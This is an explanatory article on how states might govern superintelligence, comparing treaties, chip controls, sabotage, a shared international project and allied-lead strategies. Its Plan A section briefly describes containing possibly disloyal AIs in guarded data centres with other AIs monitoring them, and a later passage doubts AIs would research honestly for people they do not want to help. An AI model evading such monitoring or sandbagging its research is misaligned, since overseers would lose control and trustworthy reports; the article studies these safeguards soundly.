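# Cooperative and coercive approaches to the international governance of superintelligence

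## What cooperative and coercive control of superintelligence mean

Superintelligence is AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and nobody has built it yet. Its international governance concerns how states might control who builds it, when, and within what limits. Proposals range from treaties and jointly owned laboratories to export bans, sabotage and air strikes, and many derive from plans to control nuclear weapons.

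A cooperative approach binds states with their consent, while a coercive approach imposes control on a state against its will, by denying it inputs or by using sanctions, sabotage or force. Most proposals contain some of both, so it helps to ask who has agreed to what in each one, and what happens to those who have not agreed.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as people do, which is a lower bar than superintelligence. Writers differ over which people they mean. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, compare AGI with the most competent people and think superintelligence may follow soon after it. Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI.

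### Why governments care who is first

The fear of coming second starts from a feedback loop. AI systems already do a crucial part of the engineering needed to build new AI systems. If better systems speed up that engineering, and this in turn produces still better systems, capability could grow much faster than human researchers alone could manage. Researchers call this an intelligence explosion. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, which Rendall and colleagues cite, more than half gave at least even odds that technological progress would be over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks. Sceptics reply that even a brilliant idea must go through procurement and production before it changes an economy or an army, and that faster thinking does not by itself speed up those steps.

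If the loop does run fast, a state that enters it a few months ahead might gain a decisive lead, an advantage large enough to impose its will on all rivals. Scholars dispute whether this could happen, but a defence ministry can plan against it without thinking it likely. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, already describes the contest over AI as one that will shape the global balance of power for decades.

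Governments also have a stake in how carefully other countries, whether allies or rivals, develop superintelligence, as well as in who builds it first. Nobody yet knows how to ensure that a system much smarter than its makers will pursue the goals they intended (the alignment problem). If the first country to build one lost control of it, the damage would extend beyond that country's borders.

### Who leads in December 2026

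The best AI systems of December 2026 are not superintelligent, though a few researchers think AGI has already arrived. They program well enough to do much of the engineering at AI companies, and governments now test their ability to break into computer systems. The United States leads, followed by China. The research group Epoch AI estimates that from 2023 to about the end of 2025, every frontier model was American and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

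The evidence from 2026 is less clear. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, examined the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 in April and estimated that it was about eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's leading models in one evaluator's tests of front-end coding. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) interpreted this result as resetting the race. But in a joint British and American government test, published by CAISI (2026) the same month, Kimi K3 performed well below the newest frontier models at cyber tasks. In October *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put the performance gap at around 3 per cent. In November Ahmed's *Beijing’s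 AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) described a gap of up to nine months.

These figures conflict less than they seem to. A percentage difference in test scores does not convert into months, and a model can match its rivals at building web pages but trail them at breaking into protected networks, which matters more to military planners. Most of the evidence fits an American lead of some months that varies by task. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counts three leading frontier companies in the United States and a changing group of dozens in China, so a Chinese government that signed an agreement would have to make many more firms comply with it.

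### Three responses to a rival's deployment

Suppose a government has strong evidence that a rival will probably be able to deploy advanced AI within two years. Deployment here means any use that affects the world, and can include starting the training run likely to produce the system. The government can let the rival deploy, agree on terms with it beforehand, or threaten to stop it.

Accepting another state's control of superintelligence avoids a fight, but that state then decides alone how careful to be and what the system is for. Everyone else lives with the result, which might be an accident, misuse, or a set of values that nobody can later change. Small states will mostly have no other choice. Great powers dislike acceptance, though they have sometimes accepted large shifts in power against them. Britain gave way to the United States as the leading power without a war between the two,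 and the United States did not strike the Soviet Union while only the Americans had the atomic bomb.

An agreement made before deployment would need at least two promises: to hold the system back until its makers can show that it is aligned, and to use it only for purposes the parties have agreed on. The first promise should be easier, because hardly anyone wants a system out of control. The second involves conflicts of interest. Most governments could accept a rival's AI that looks for new drugs, but research in physics might yield an energy source or a weapon, and even a programme to prevent global catastrophes could involve surveillance that other states would resent.

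The main difficulty is commitment, because each side needs grounds to believe that the other is keeping its word. Inspectors might visit data centres, governments might give notice of large training runs, and engineers might design hardware that will not start a run until both governments approve it. It is unknown whether any of these measures would satisfy a suspicious great power.

Coercion is attractive because a state can do it alone. It might begin with sanctions on finance, trade or cloud computing, go on to espionage and sabotage, and end with strikes on data centres. Iran's nuclear programme has faced a similar range of measures: economic sanctions, the Stuxnet computer worm, which destroyed many of its centrifuges, and air strikes in 2025. Sanctions and sabotage tend to delay a determined state more than they stop it, and they are weaker against richer states. The main risk is escalation,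 because each failed measure makes a harsher one more likely, and the two leading countries in AI both have nuclear weapons.

All three responses depend on the government knowing how far its rival has progressed. Governments have judged this poorly in the past, both underestimating and overestimating their rivals. The speed of the Soviet atomic bomb project surprised American officials in the 1940s, and in the late 1950s American analysts overestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union had.

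In theory, a prior agreement seems the least bad of these options. However, it is unclear why the leading state should sign, since it would be giving up something its rivals do not have. One answer is that its rivals might otherwise band together and act against it while they still can. If that is right, an agreement needs some threat behind it, and cooperation and coercion are not fully separate alternatives.

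### The range between consent and force

A treaty could cap the size of AI training runs and require its members to stop selling chips to any state that exceeds the cap. A member that signed freely has consented to the cap and, in advance, to the embargo, but for a state that never signed, the embargo is plain coercion.

Threats can also support agreement. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a proposed form of deterrence in which rivals sabotage any project that seeks AI dominance. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* takes up this idea and describes the safest likely path as one where the United States and China raise their capabilities slowly and together while the threat of sabotage continues. Both countries would have reason to want the slow pace, but fear of sabotage would keep them to it.

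Deterrence means preventing an act by threatening a response that would make it not worth doing. For deterrence to work, the other side must believe that it will be punished if it acts. It must also believe that it will not be punished if it holds back, because otherwise it gains nothing by restraint. Emery‑Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, remark that credible assurances matter as much as credible threats but are far less appreciated. Formal treaties are one way to provide such assurances.

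States that want only safety can still frighten each other. A government that fears falling behind builds data centres and makes its research secret. Its rival cannot tell whether the purpose is protection or dominance, so it prepares for the worse case and seems to confirm the first government's fears. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma. AI capabilities make it worse because nobody can count them the way analysts count planes or missiles, and tests of what a model can do are often very inaccurate. Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that American talk of a race could push it into one.

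Non-proliferation means limiting a technology to those who already have it. It can be a bargain, as in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and admit inspectors in return for help with civilian nuclear energy. Supplier countries can also impose it without the consent of the countries they restrict, through export controls, which are national rules that restrict the sale of goods such as advanced chips abroad.

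### Four options for military AI

Emery‑Xu and colleagues sort the possible regimes by who enforces them and by whether they intervene in a technology's development, spread, or use. They see considerable room for professional norms and national standards in civilian AI, but little in states' military sectors. Scientists' disapproval will not hold back a government that expects to gain power over its rivals, and a country that restricts only itself is much like one that disarms alone and hopes for world peace. They think four options might work.

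Of the options, monitored limits rely most on consent. States agree to cap development, for instance by forbidding training runs above a set amount of computation, and let others check that they comply. Each government could enforce the cap at home or, in a stronger version, an international agency could refuse permission for a run. This option deals most directly with dangers that arise during development, such as a badly aligned system, but it also requires the most from the great powers, which would have to open their own facilities to inspection. Emery‑Xu and colleagues list the arms control treaties since 1868 and find no clear case in which major powers accepted verified limits on developing a powerful military technology that had no substitute. They also say a cap could backfire by keeping competitors close together, since more of them might then be within reach of a breakthrough and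 have more reason to cheat or skimp on safety.

An international monopoly gives one jointly controlled body the sole right to develop the most advanced AI. The idea is modeled on the Acheson–Lilienthal Report of 1946, an American plan, never adopted, to put uranium and thorium under international control from the mine onward. An AI version might control the supply of advanced chips. Inspection would then be easier than under a cap, because inspectors would only need to check whether anyone outside the body had the hardware for a large training run, not what each run was for.

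The monopoly requires a great deal of consent from its founders, who hand over a technology they could have kept, but it denies that technology to everyone else. How cooperative or coercive it is therefore depends on which states are members. Emery‑Xu and colleagues raise the possibility that the United States and the European Union might pool their resources and pull so far ahead that other great powers stopped competing. China would not have consented to any part of such a scheme. Emery‑Xu and colleagues also suggest building the joint body's facilities somewhere exposed, so that a major power could destroy them with conventional weapons if another state captured the institution. An arrangement that its members had joined freely would then include a threat of force.

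Non-proliferation with norms of use is more coercive. A few states keep the technology and agree on how to use it. They deny it to other states but compensate them, perhaps with access to AI services that run on machines the few states own. This approach requires little inspection of the great powers, because customs officers and intelligence services can track goods moving between countries more easily than anyone can monitor activity within them. Cheating also matters less when several states already have the technology. The tenth state to acquire nuclear weapons, for example, changed the balance of power far less than the first.

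This option has the strongest precedent, and Emery‑Xu and colleagues rate it the most feasible. Its weakness is that shutting everyone else out does not stop the club's members from competing with one another. Once the United States and the Soviet Union could each retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack (a "second strike"), another warhead added little, so they could agree to hold fewer. But if each further advance in AI keeps bringing a real advantage, the members will go on taking risks to get ahead of one another.

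Hegemony by one actor is the most coercive arrangement. It could come about without fighting, through economies of scale or a technical lead that keeps growing, or the leader could use a temporary advantage to stop others from ever catching up. The other states do not consent in any of these cases. Emery‑Xu and colleagues call this outcome "perhaps not unlikely" and note that the United States might have tried it during its brief nuclear monopoly.

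They leave open which of the four would work best. A government's preference will depend on where it thinks it stands. One that is unsure whether it would win a race has good reason to want limits on racing, while one that expects to win will lose interest in limits or favour those that keep newcomers out. An American lead of a disputed number of months falls between these cases, because Washington may think it worth protecting but it is hardly big enough to make the outcome certain.

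### Why control starts with chips

Whichever arrangement states choose, someone must be able to see who is building what. Developers need algorithms, data and compute to make an advanced model, and of these only compute is physical, hard to hide and hard to make.

Emery‑Xu and colleagues estimate that the computing power for many frontier applications cost around $100 million in 2024, which already excluded most actors. The supply chain is also concentrated. Only one company, ASML, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, and Taiwan produces a large share of the chips. American export controls exploit these chokepoints, and an international regime could do the same by recording each advanced chip from the factory to the data centre or by fitting it with a tracker. Training a model takes vastly more computing power than running one, so far fewer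 organisations could build a dangerous system than could use it. Inspectors would therefore have fewer organisations to monitor if they focused on training.

Algorithms cannot be controlled in this way. Anyone who has one can easily copy it, and a thief can take a copy without removing the original. Many people have the skill to write them. In the United States, a law against publishing them might also violate the constitutional protection of free speech. Data raise similar problems.

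The speed at which abilities have spread in 2026 supports this. Since January, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of only four months, according to Epoch AI. Copying may partly explain why the gap is so small. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, has accused Moonshot AI of "distilling" Anthropic's technology, which means training a model on the answers of another. Whether or not the accusation is true, distillation can transfer abilities between countries without a shipment that customs could inspect.

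Controlling chips is still an imperfect way to control superintelligence. Chip controls work only while the target state cannot make its own chips. They also depend on the supplier's willingness to maintain them, and the United States has loosened its rules more than once, for example by letting Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Better algorithms also keep reducing the computing power needed for a given result. In image recognition, the requirement has repeatedly halved in less than a year. So far, the most advanced models have still used more compute each year, so access to chips determines who can build them, but not who can match last year's best models. Rendall and colleagues expect that in the long run better algorithms will probably let actors develop superintelligence on widely available hardware. Counting advanced chips would then no longer reveal who was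 building it.

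## Agreed limits and a shared international project

The case for cooperation is that losing control of superintelligence would endanger every country, including the one that built it. Its citizens would be as exposed as everyone else's, so building it first would gain the country little. Even rivals who disagree about most things would share an interest in preventing this, as the United States and the Soviet Union shared an interest in avoiding nuclear war. They could each stop development at an agreed limit, or they could build the most advanced systems together and forbid anyone to build them separately.

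### Why restraint could pay both sides

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models the gain with a formula for the risk of catastrophe in any given month:

*risk = (h + k × speed) × e^(−S)*

Here *h* is the danger of using AI at its present level, *k* is the danger of each further step in capability, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. A pause sets the speed to zero, so the danger from further steps disappears. Safety research continues during the pause, which raises *S* and reduces the remaining danger. In Gan's example, a year of ordinary safety research cuts the risk at every later level to about 36 per cent of what it would have been.

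In Gan's example, full-speed development carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, and a 12-month pause lowers that to 40 per cent. Gan takes both numbers as inputs from a scenario by forecasters, and sets the value of safety research so that the pause produces this drop. The model can therefore be used to explain how restraint could help, but a government cannot use it to estimate how much.

Whether a country gains by cheating on a pause depends on how much the pause lowers the risk of catastrophe. Suppose control of superintelligence is worth 100 points to the country that gets it, while a catastrophe and a rival's victory are both worth nothing. Two equal rivals who race at a 75 per cent risk can each expect 12.5 points. If both pause and the risk falls to 40 per cent, each can expect 30. A country that secretly broke the pause would be certain to beat its rival but would bring back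 the higher risk. It could expect only 25 points, so it would do better to keep the agreement. If racing instead carries a 25 per cent risk and pausing lowers it to 10 per cent, a country can expect 45 points from keeping the agreement but 75 from successfully cheating.

Governments would therefore need little policing if they think the danger is extreme, but a lot if they think it is moderate. In Gan's own game, which has more detailed payoffs, both countries gain from mutual restraint but are still tempted to advance in secret. Restraint can hold if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from restraint. Racing is also a stable outcome, because a country that expects its rival to race has no reason to stop alone.

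A leader that halts unilaterally stays ahead for some time. In Gan's scenario, a follower that starts six months behind takes 12 months to catch up, because it makes most of its progress by learning from the leader and has less to learn as the gap closes. The follower then moves ahead, and nothing in the arrangement slows it.

### A treaty to halt development

The most complete draft agreement for a mutual halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out fifteen articles with a commentary on each. They think developers are not on course to solve the alignment problem in time, and that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify a halt, possibly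 for decades. They concede that a halt would mean forgoing useful AI, giving up the American lead and imposing costs on industry, and that the political will for it does not exist.

Members would promise not to build superintelligence and not to permit work that brings it materially closer. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test for that ability, so the working rules limit computation instead and treat anyone who exceeds the limits without permission as seeking superintelligence. The limits are measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps in a training run.

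| Training run | Rule for members |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or oversight |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance approval, approved methods only, monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model older than the agreement, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

In the monitored band, the developer must open its training code and data to inspection before training starts. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and the agreement's technical body can order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities. That body can also exempt uses it considers safe, such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology. People could keep using the models they already have.

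The ban would immediately prohibit training runs as large as that of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the frontier in 2025, which took about three times the permitted computation. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because algorithms improve, and they cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. On that trend, a run at the limit in late 2026 would achieve what took four or five times as much computation in mid-2025. They would rather limit abilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

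To enforce a limit on training, inspectors must know where the chips are. Members would have 120 days to find every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and bring it into a declared site open to inspectors. Large data centres could stay where they are and in private hands, while owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely. The threshold is 16 chips because one hidden cluster of that size would be of little use for a forbidden run. It would need about a week to perform 10²² operations but two years to perform 10²⁴. Monitors would also follow new chips from the factory to a declared site. Gathering the chips would also make it easier for other states to disable them if a member broke the agreement.

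The draft also restricts research, which arms control treaties seldom do. Scher and colleagues call this "controversial and normally a bad idea", but consider it necessary because better algorithms would eventually make any control on chips ineffective. Members would control or ban research into better training methods, training spread across many small sites, and better AI chips. Nobody could fund, teach or publish banned research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers who had worked on restricted topics and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

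Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even outside government. American courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. AI knowledge has also spread much further than nuclear knowledge had in 1946. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, whom states might track, but that millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI.

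The draft concentrates on training because in August 2025 it was not obvious that existing models could advance AI research by themselves. Scher and colleagues argue that if models could do so, governments would have to control how people run them as well as how they train them, which would require more invasive inspection. AI systems now do much of the engineering at AI companies, so negotiators starting from this text today would probably need those controls from the beginning.

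### Who governs the halt, and where it relies on force

An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. Below it, the technical body would coordinate inspections and, in an emergency, could immediately change the limits for up to thirty days. Scher and colleagues give the two powers this position because no agreement could work without them. Other members could suggest amendments, but only the council could adopt them, so the two powers could change the rules after other countries had joined without asking for their consent again.

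The need for consensus also makes the agreement harder to enforce against its two strongest members. The council must approve any surprise inspection, so the United States or China could veto one on its own territory. Either could also block a finding that it had broken the rules. The draft lets both countries use their own intelligence services for monitoring and gives them everything the technical body learns.

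The draft backs the agreement with force. A member with credible evidence that someone is about to develop superintelligence may take "Protective Actions": sabotage by cyberattack, seizure of chips, or military strikes on the hardware. Unless time is short, it should try sanctions and diplomacy first. It should also publish its reasons and stop when the threat has gone. It does not need the council's permission, but the council reviews the action afterwards, presumably under the same consensus rule, which would let a great power block its own censure.

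Members accept these measures in advance and promise not to retaliate against them. The use of force is therefore formally consensual, though a nuclear power seems unlikely to treat an air strike on its data centres as routine treaty enforcement. Scher and colleagues prefer to write the threat down because they think deterrence works better when everyone knows what will happen, and because written conditions may restrain abuse.

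The draft is plainly coercive towards states that never joined. Members would refuse to sell them AI chips or the equipment to make them, and could also use Protective Actions against them. The draft justifies this by the right of self-defence under the United Nations Charter. The Charter recognises that right where an armed attack occurs, and applying it to a training run that has not yet begun would stretch it a long way. Non-members could still rent monitored computing power inside member states, and the prospect of owning chips again is meant to encourage them to join.

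### Plan A: advance together, then pause

A halt on these terms would stop development below the level of the best models of 2025, while Plan A would let it go much further. *AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026 and written by six authors including Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo, describes Plan A year by year. It is a recommendation to the United States, not a prediction. In this scenario, American leaders make good decisions throughout, while other governments behave as the authors expect them to in reality. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, ten years later than it otherwise would. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the authors think people cannot prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready.

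In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race. Each declares its chips, and all new training stops while they negotiate. Training then resumes under rules described in *Executive summary* (2026), an unofficial digest that quotes the scenario at length. Leading companies must publish their algorithms and give others access to their models, so that each government can see the other side's research and object to it. The companies do not publish the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a secret project could then use the models.

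Alexander (2026), who wrote parts of the scenario, explains its next steps in *Introducing Plan A*. From the early 2030s, companies such as Anthropic and DeepSeek train stronger models in data centres that both countries audit. The two governments set a ceiling on capability and raise it together. In 2035 they pause development at the level of top human experts. For about five years, vast numbers of these AIs work on alignment inside guarded data centres, with slow network connections and other AIs watching them, so that even a disloyal system could not get out. The governments restart development in 2040, when they are confident that the AIs are aligned.

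The plan begins with training runs but also covers factories and the wider economy. AIs this capable could more than double output in a year, and a small difference in growth rates would soon upset the balance between the two powers. Alexander calculates that if America grew by 150 per cent a year and China by 100 per cent, the American economy would be nine times larger than China's after ten years. The two countries therefore confine AI-driven growth to special zones that everyone can monitor.

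Larsen and his co-authors chose this path over an indefinite halt mainly because they expect treaties to collapse. The agreements that limited American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons lasted about three decades, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted far less. They also assume that each side might hide about 1.5 per cent of its chips, and calculate that a secret project of that size would need a little more than a decade to become decisive. If a halt came without a plan for using that time, whoever cheated could end up with superintelligence.

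In passages that *Executive summary* quotes, they advise readers who think an agreement would last and more capable AI would not help much with safety to prefer a full stop to their plan. They think a full stop might plausibly break down within about a decade. Scher and colleagues disagree with them about how useful more capable AI would be, arguing that early AGI may be too weak to solve the alignment of superintelligence and that AI strong enough to solve it may already be dangerous. For the plan to work, these systems must either be aligned already or do honest research for people they do not want to help, and Scher and colleagues consider both unlikely.

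Pausing at such a high level of AI capability makes a breakdown of the agreement more dangerous. On the scenario's default course, AI that surpasses the top human experts is only two months away from superintelligence. If the agreement between two governments collapsed in 2037, the race that followed would be far shorter than if they had abandoned a ban at 10²⁴ operations.

Plan A includes a provision called Mutually Assured Compute Destruction, meant to prevent a race if the agreement ends. China would build its new data centres in Canada and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, each within easy reach of the other's army. If the agreement ended, American and Canadian forces would move to seize the Chinese chips, and China would destroy them before they could be taken. The United States would likewise destroy its chips in Mongolia as Chinese forces moved in, so neither side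 would have enough left for a race. Larsen accepts that building so many data centres is wise only if secret projects are a serious danger and both verification and destruction are reliable.

Washington and Beijing agree to all of this freely, including the threat to their own property. Other countries get access to the AIs, data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth, but little say in decisions, and Alexander remarks that the plan does not strictly need them. It is also unclear how the two powers would settle disagreements. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) objects that the scenario explains in detail how governments would see each other's computing, and how they could destroy it, but contains no procedure for deciding anything. The governments would have to decide, for example, how fast to raise the ceiling and when the AIs are safe enough.

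### How an agreement might end

Most proposals treat a halt as temporary, but few explain who would end it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed arms control and environmental treaties and found none with specific conditions for its own termination. They mostly regulate how a dissatisfied member can leave. A nuclear treaty can work without termination conditions because nobody is waiting for the benefits of more warheads, but people do expect benefits from more capable AI, so signatories would want to know what conditions would end the halt.

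Governments may be waiting for different things before resuming AI development. One that feared losing control of AI would want to resume once researchers had solved alignment, while one that feared mass unemployment or a military imbalance might see no reason to resume even then. Finke therefore thinks a good condition for resuming must above all track the real danger. It should also leave governments enough freedom that they do not break the agreement, and everyone should be able to tell when it has been met. These aims conflict, since a fixed date is clear but unrelated to safety, while progress in alignment is what matters and is very hard to measure. Companies with money at stake would also try to satisfy any condition only on paper.

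If the treaty has no end date, international law generally lets it end only when all the parties consent, so one government can block this. A fixed term avoids the problem, but if developers expect no renewal, they will spend the last years preparing to race when it expires. A council of experts could base the decision to end the treaty on scientific evidence, but it might weigh unemployment against extinction differently from the governments it advised, and they would resent being bound by its decision.

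Finke recommends combining these. The parties would agree to a fixed period and found a new organisation at the start. By the end of the period, the organisation would specify the conditions under which developers could safely continue. A state could withdraw earlier in extraordinary circumstances. This gives the world time to learn what safety requires before writing it into rules. It also shifts the argument to who appoints the organisation's members, since each government will try to place people who share its view of the risk.

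Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for ending the halt, including a record of solved alignment problems over several years, an expert consensus on methods, and strong controls on misuse. Under their draft, the Executive Council would make the decision, and either the United States or China could prolong the halt alone. Whichever country expected to fall behind after a restart would have a motive to prolong the halt, and could give safety as its reason.

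Leaving early is harder still. Like several arms control treaties, the draft agreement lets a state withdraw after 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. But the state must first export or destroy its chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment, and it remains open to attack if it then pursues superintelligence. Scher and colleagues know of no earlier treaty with withdrawal terms this demanding. They point to North Korea, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and went on to build weapons despite sanctions. Because a country must give up its whole AI industry to leave, the right to withdraw is mostly a formality. This protects the other members but gives a cautious government a reason not to join.

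Finke proposes only four months' notice for withdrawal so that members could respond in time if a country outside the agreement began to build a huge data centre. The fastest large AI data centre so far took about four months to build. Longer notice would better protect the remaining members from a country that withdraws, but it would also delay a member's response to outsiders. The better the agreement controls chips worldwide, the less members need a short notice period.

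### A single international project

Limits on national programmes leave governments with their own laboratories and engineers, and still suspicious of one another. An international monopoly on advanced AI development would remove the rival laboratories. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed one in 2023, called the Multinational AGI Consortium. Its members would enforce a moratorium on advanced AI development by everyone else, though companies could still build narrow AI. The consortium would put safety first, work under tight security and share the benefits equitably among the signatories. They deliberately did not address whether governments would accept the proposal.

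Much would depend on who owned the shared project. CERN, the European physics laboratory, is a common model: its member states pay according to national income and have one vote each. That suits basic research with no military use, but a country that leads in AI might well refuse to exchange its lead for one vote among many. MacAskill and Hadshar, of the research group Forethought, have instead proposed a commercial model based on Intelsat, which a group of mostly Western countries founded in 1964 to run a global system of communications satellites. Intelsat gave votes in proportion to investment. The American member began with about 61 per cent and managed the system. Under the permanent agreement of 1973, no member could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes on the governing board. The United States accepted a shrinking share of a larger system than it would have built alone, and its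 partners got a service they could not have built.

Intelsat is an imperfect model for a shared superintelligence project. AI could help build better AI, so an early majority owner might gain a lead that made the later dilution of its share irrelevant. Intelsat's early majority owner had no such opportunity, because a satellite network does not help build better satellite networks. The Soviet Union also stayed outside Intelsat and set up a rival system, which was harmless in telecommunications, but a rival superintelligence project would defeat the purpose of a shared one.

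Staffing and location raise the same worry about capture. The people who can build frontier AI mostly work for American and Chinese companies, so the project would have to hire them or contract the work to their employers. Engineers from many countries could watch one another for misconduct, but they could also take the methods back to their own countries. Whichever country hosted the data centres could seize them in a crisis. A gentler safeguard than the exposed site that Emery‑Xu and colleagues suggest would be to divide the hardware among several countries, or to encrypt the model so that it runs only when several governments supply their parts of the key. Either measure would also let more governments stop the project for reasons unrelated to safety.

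Members could share the benefits as income or as access to the finished AI at cost. The project could offer the same to poorer countries in return for staying out of the field, on the model of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Discoveries with military uses are harder to share. If someone uses the AI to find a way to locate submarines, the members must choose between sharing it, which endangers every country that relies on submarines, and suppressing it, which they can do only if they trust the people who found it.

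The main attraction of a shared project is simpler inspection, since inspectors would look for large clusters outside the project instead of reading anyone's code. This argument was more persuasive when few organisations owned such hardware. As Gan points out, developers use the same chips for research and to serve customers, and companies now need enormous numbers of them for everyday services. Either the international body would have to take over those services for the whole world, or inspectors would again have to check what privately owned chips are doing.

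Some of the intrusion would also move to the project itself. Members would worry less about each other's data centres and more that a few insiders at the project might train the AI to serve their own government. They would need their own experts inside it, with access to everything. Members would also lose more sovereignty than under a cap. A state that accepts a cap keeps its companies and engineers and can resume development if the agreement fails. After some years of an international monopoly, a member might have no national programme to go back to.

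### Would one project concentrate too much power?

Critics object that a single project would create what people fear from a race, a body that controls superintelligence and has no rival to check it. If its leaders turned corrupt, or its AI had a hidden flaw, no second project could expose the problem or resist the result. A monopoly founded by two governments might also serve their interests much better than everyone else's. A milder form of this objection applies to the draft halt. Scher and colleagues admit that it contains tools an authoritarian government could abuse, including centralised chips and files on researchers.

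Defenders reply that the alternative is worse. Scher and colleagues argue that, on the present course, a private company will probably build superintelligence, and between one and ten people may control it. Several governments would at least oversee an international body, and each could withhold money, chips or consent. This is a fair point if the race would otherwise end with one winner. It is weaker if several companies and countries would otherwise remain close in capability, because an international monopoly would then remove an existing balance of power.

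Plan A is partly a response to this objection. It keeps several companies working in both countries, requires them to show each other their methods, and uses AIs from one developer to monitor those of another. Other developers' systems might then detect a flaw in one company's system, a check that a monopoly could imitate only by running competing teams. The drawback is that if the agreement fails, the rival companies still exist, with their own staff and the backing of their own governments.

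Scher and colleagues have a more basic doubt about building superintelligence jointly in the near future, which is that nobody, including an international institution, knows how to align it. A monopoly removes the pressure to hurry, which may be the largest single cause of carelessness, but its members would still have to decide to wait, perhaps for decades, while funding a project that mainly delayed superintelligence. Scher and colleagues therefore place a globally monitored project at the end of their proposed halt, as one of the conditions for lifting it.

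The choice of founders would also determine which states would be coerced. If the United States and China founded the project together, the coercion would fall on states that had little prospect of building superintelligence anyway. An Intelsat for AI that began with the United States and its allies would be easier to negotiate, since they already share intelligence and control most of the chip supply chain, but China would then face a moratorium enforced by a coalition that was itself building superintelligence.

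## Keeping one state or alliance ahead

People who want an American or allied lead usually believe that somebody will build superintelligence whatever governments promise. The wealth and military power at stake are enormous, and better algorithms put the work within reach of more developers every year. On this view, if one country abstained, someone else would build it first.

Supporters of this approach also doubt that a rival would keep an agreement. A government that took superintelligence seriously enough to sign a treaty would know what it could gain by breaking it, and a few months of hidden work might be enough. In their view, the remaining choice is who develops superintelligence first. Voters, courts and journalists can expose an elected government's mistakes and remove it from office, while a one-party state could use superintelligence to watch its citizens and make its rule permanent.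 Supporters conclude that democracies should develop it first and then set terms that other countries have good reason to accept.

A country that races because it thinks a race is inevitable helps make it inevitable. Which government wins also matters only if the winner can control the AI it builds, and an elected government with that much power might not stay accountable for long. Still, someone with little faith in the US government could accept the argument if they judge that a Chinese lead would be worse than an American one, and that one of the two will happen.

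### Three calls for a lead in 2024

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the argument in *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay series. He thought AGI was plausible by 2027 and that an intelligence explosion could then compress a decade of progress into a year or less, giving one state a decisive lead. He expected the US government to be running its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028. In the meantime, he wanted AI companies to guard their secrets much better, because a rival whose spies stole them could catch up.

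Aschenbrenner thought it was fanciful to hope for a safety treaty, because in a close race breaking out of it would be too easy and too tempting. He proposed that a tight alliance of democracies build superintelligence and then offer other countries a share of its peaceful benefits if they agreed not to build their own. His model was the American offer of civilian nuclear technology to countries that renounced nuclear weapons.

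Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described a similar coalition in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024. Its members would secure their supply chains, build quickly, and block or delay their adversaries' access to chips and chip-making equipment. They would use AI to gain military superiority, but share AI's benefits with any country that supported their strategy of promoting democracy. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would eventually do better to stop competing and accept the same offer.

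The members of such a coalition consent to it. Countries that join later also consent, but the offer becomes harder to refuse as the coalition grows stronger. Adversaries lose access to chips without agreeing to anything, and if they eventually accept the coalition's terms, it is because they expect to lose.

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The program would rely mainly on private companies, whereas the original Manhattan Project built the atomic bomb in government laboratories. The Commission wanted the government to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre firms, and the Defense Department to give those firms' orders the highest priority with suppliers. The recommendation did not explain how to keep an AGI under control or what the United States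 would do with it.

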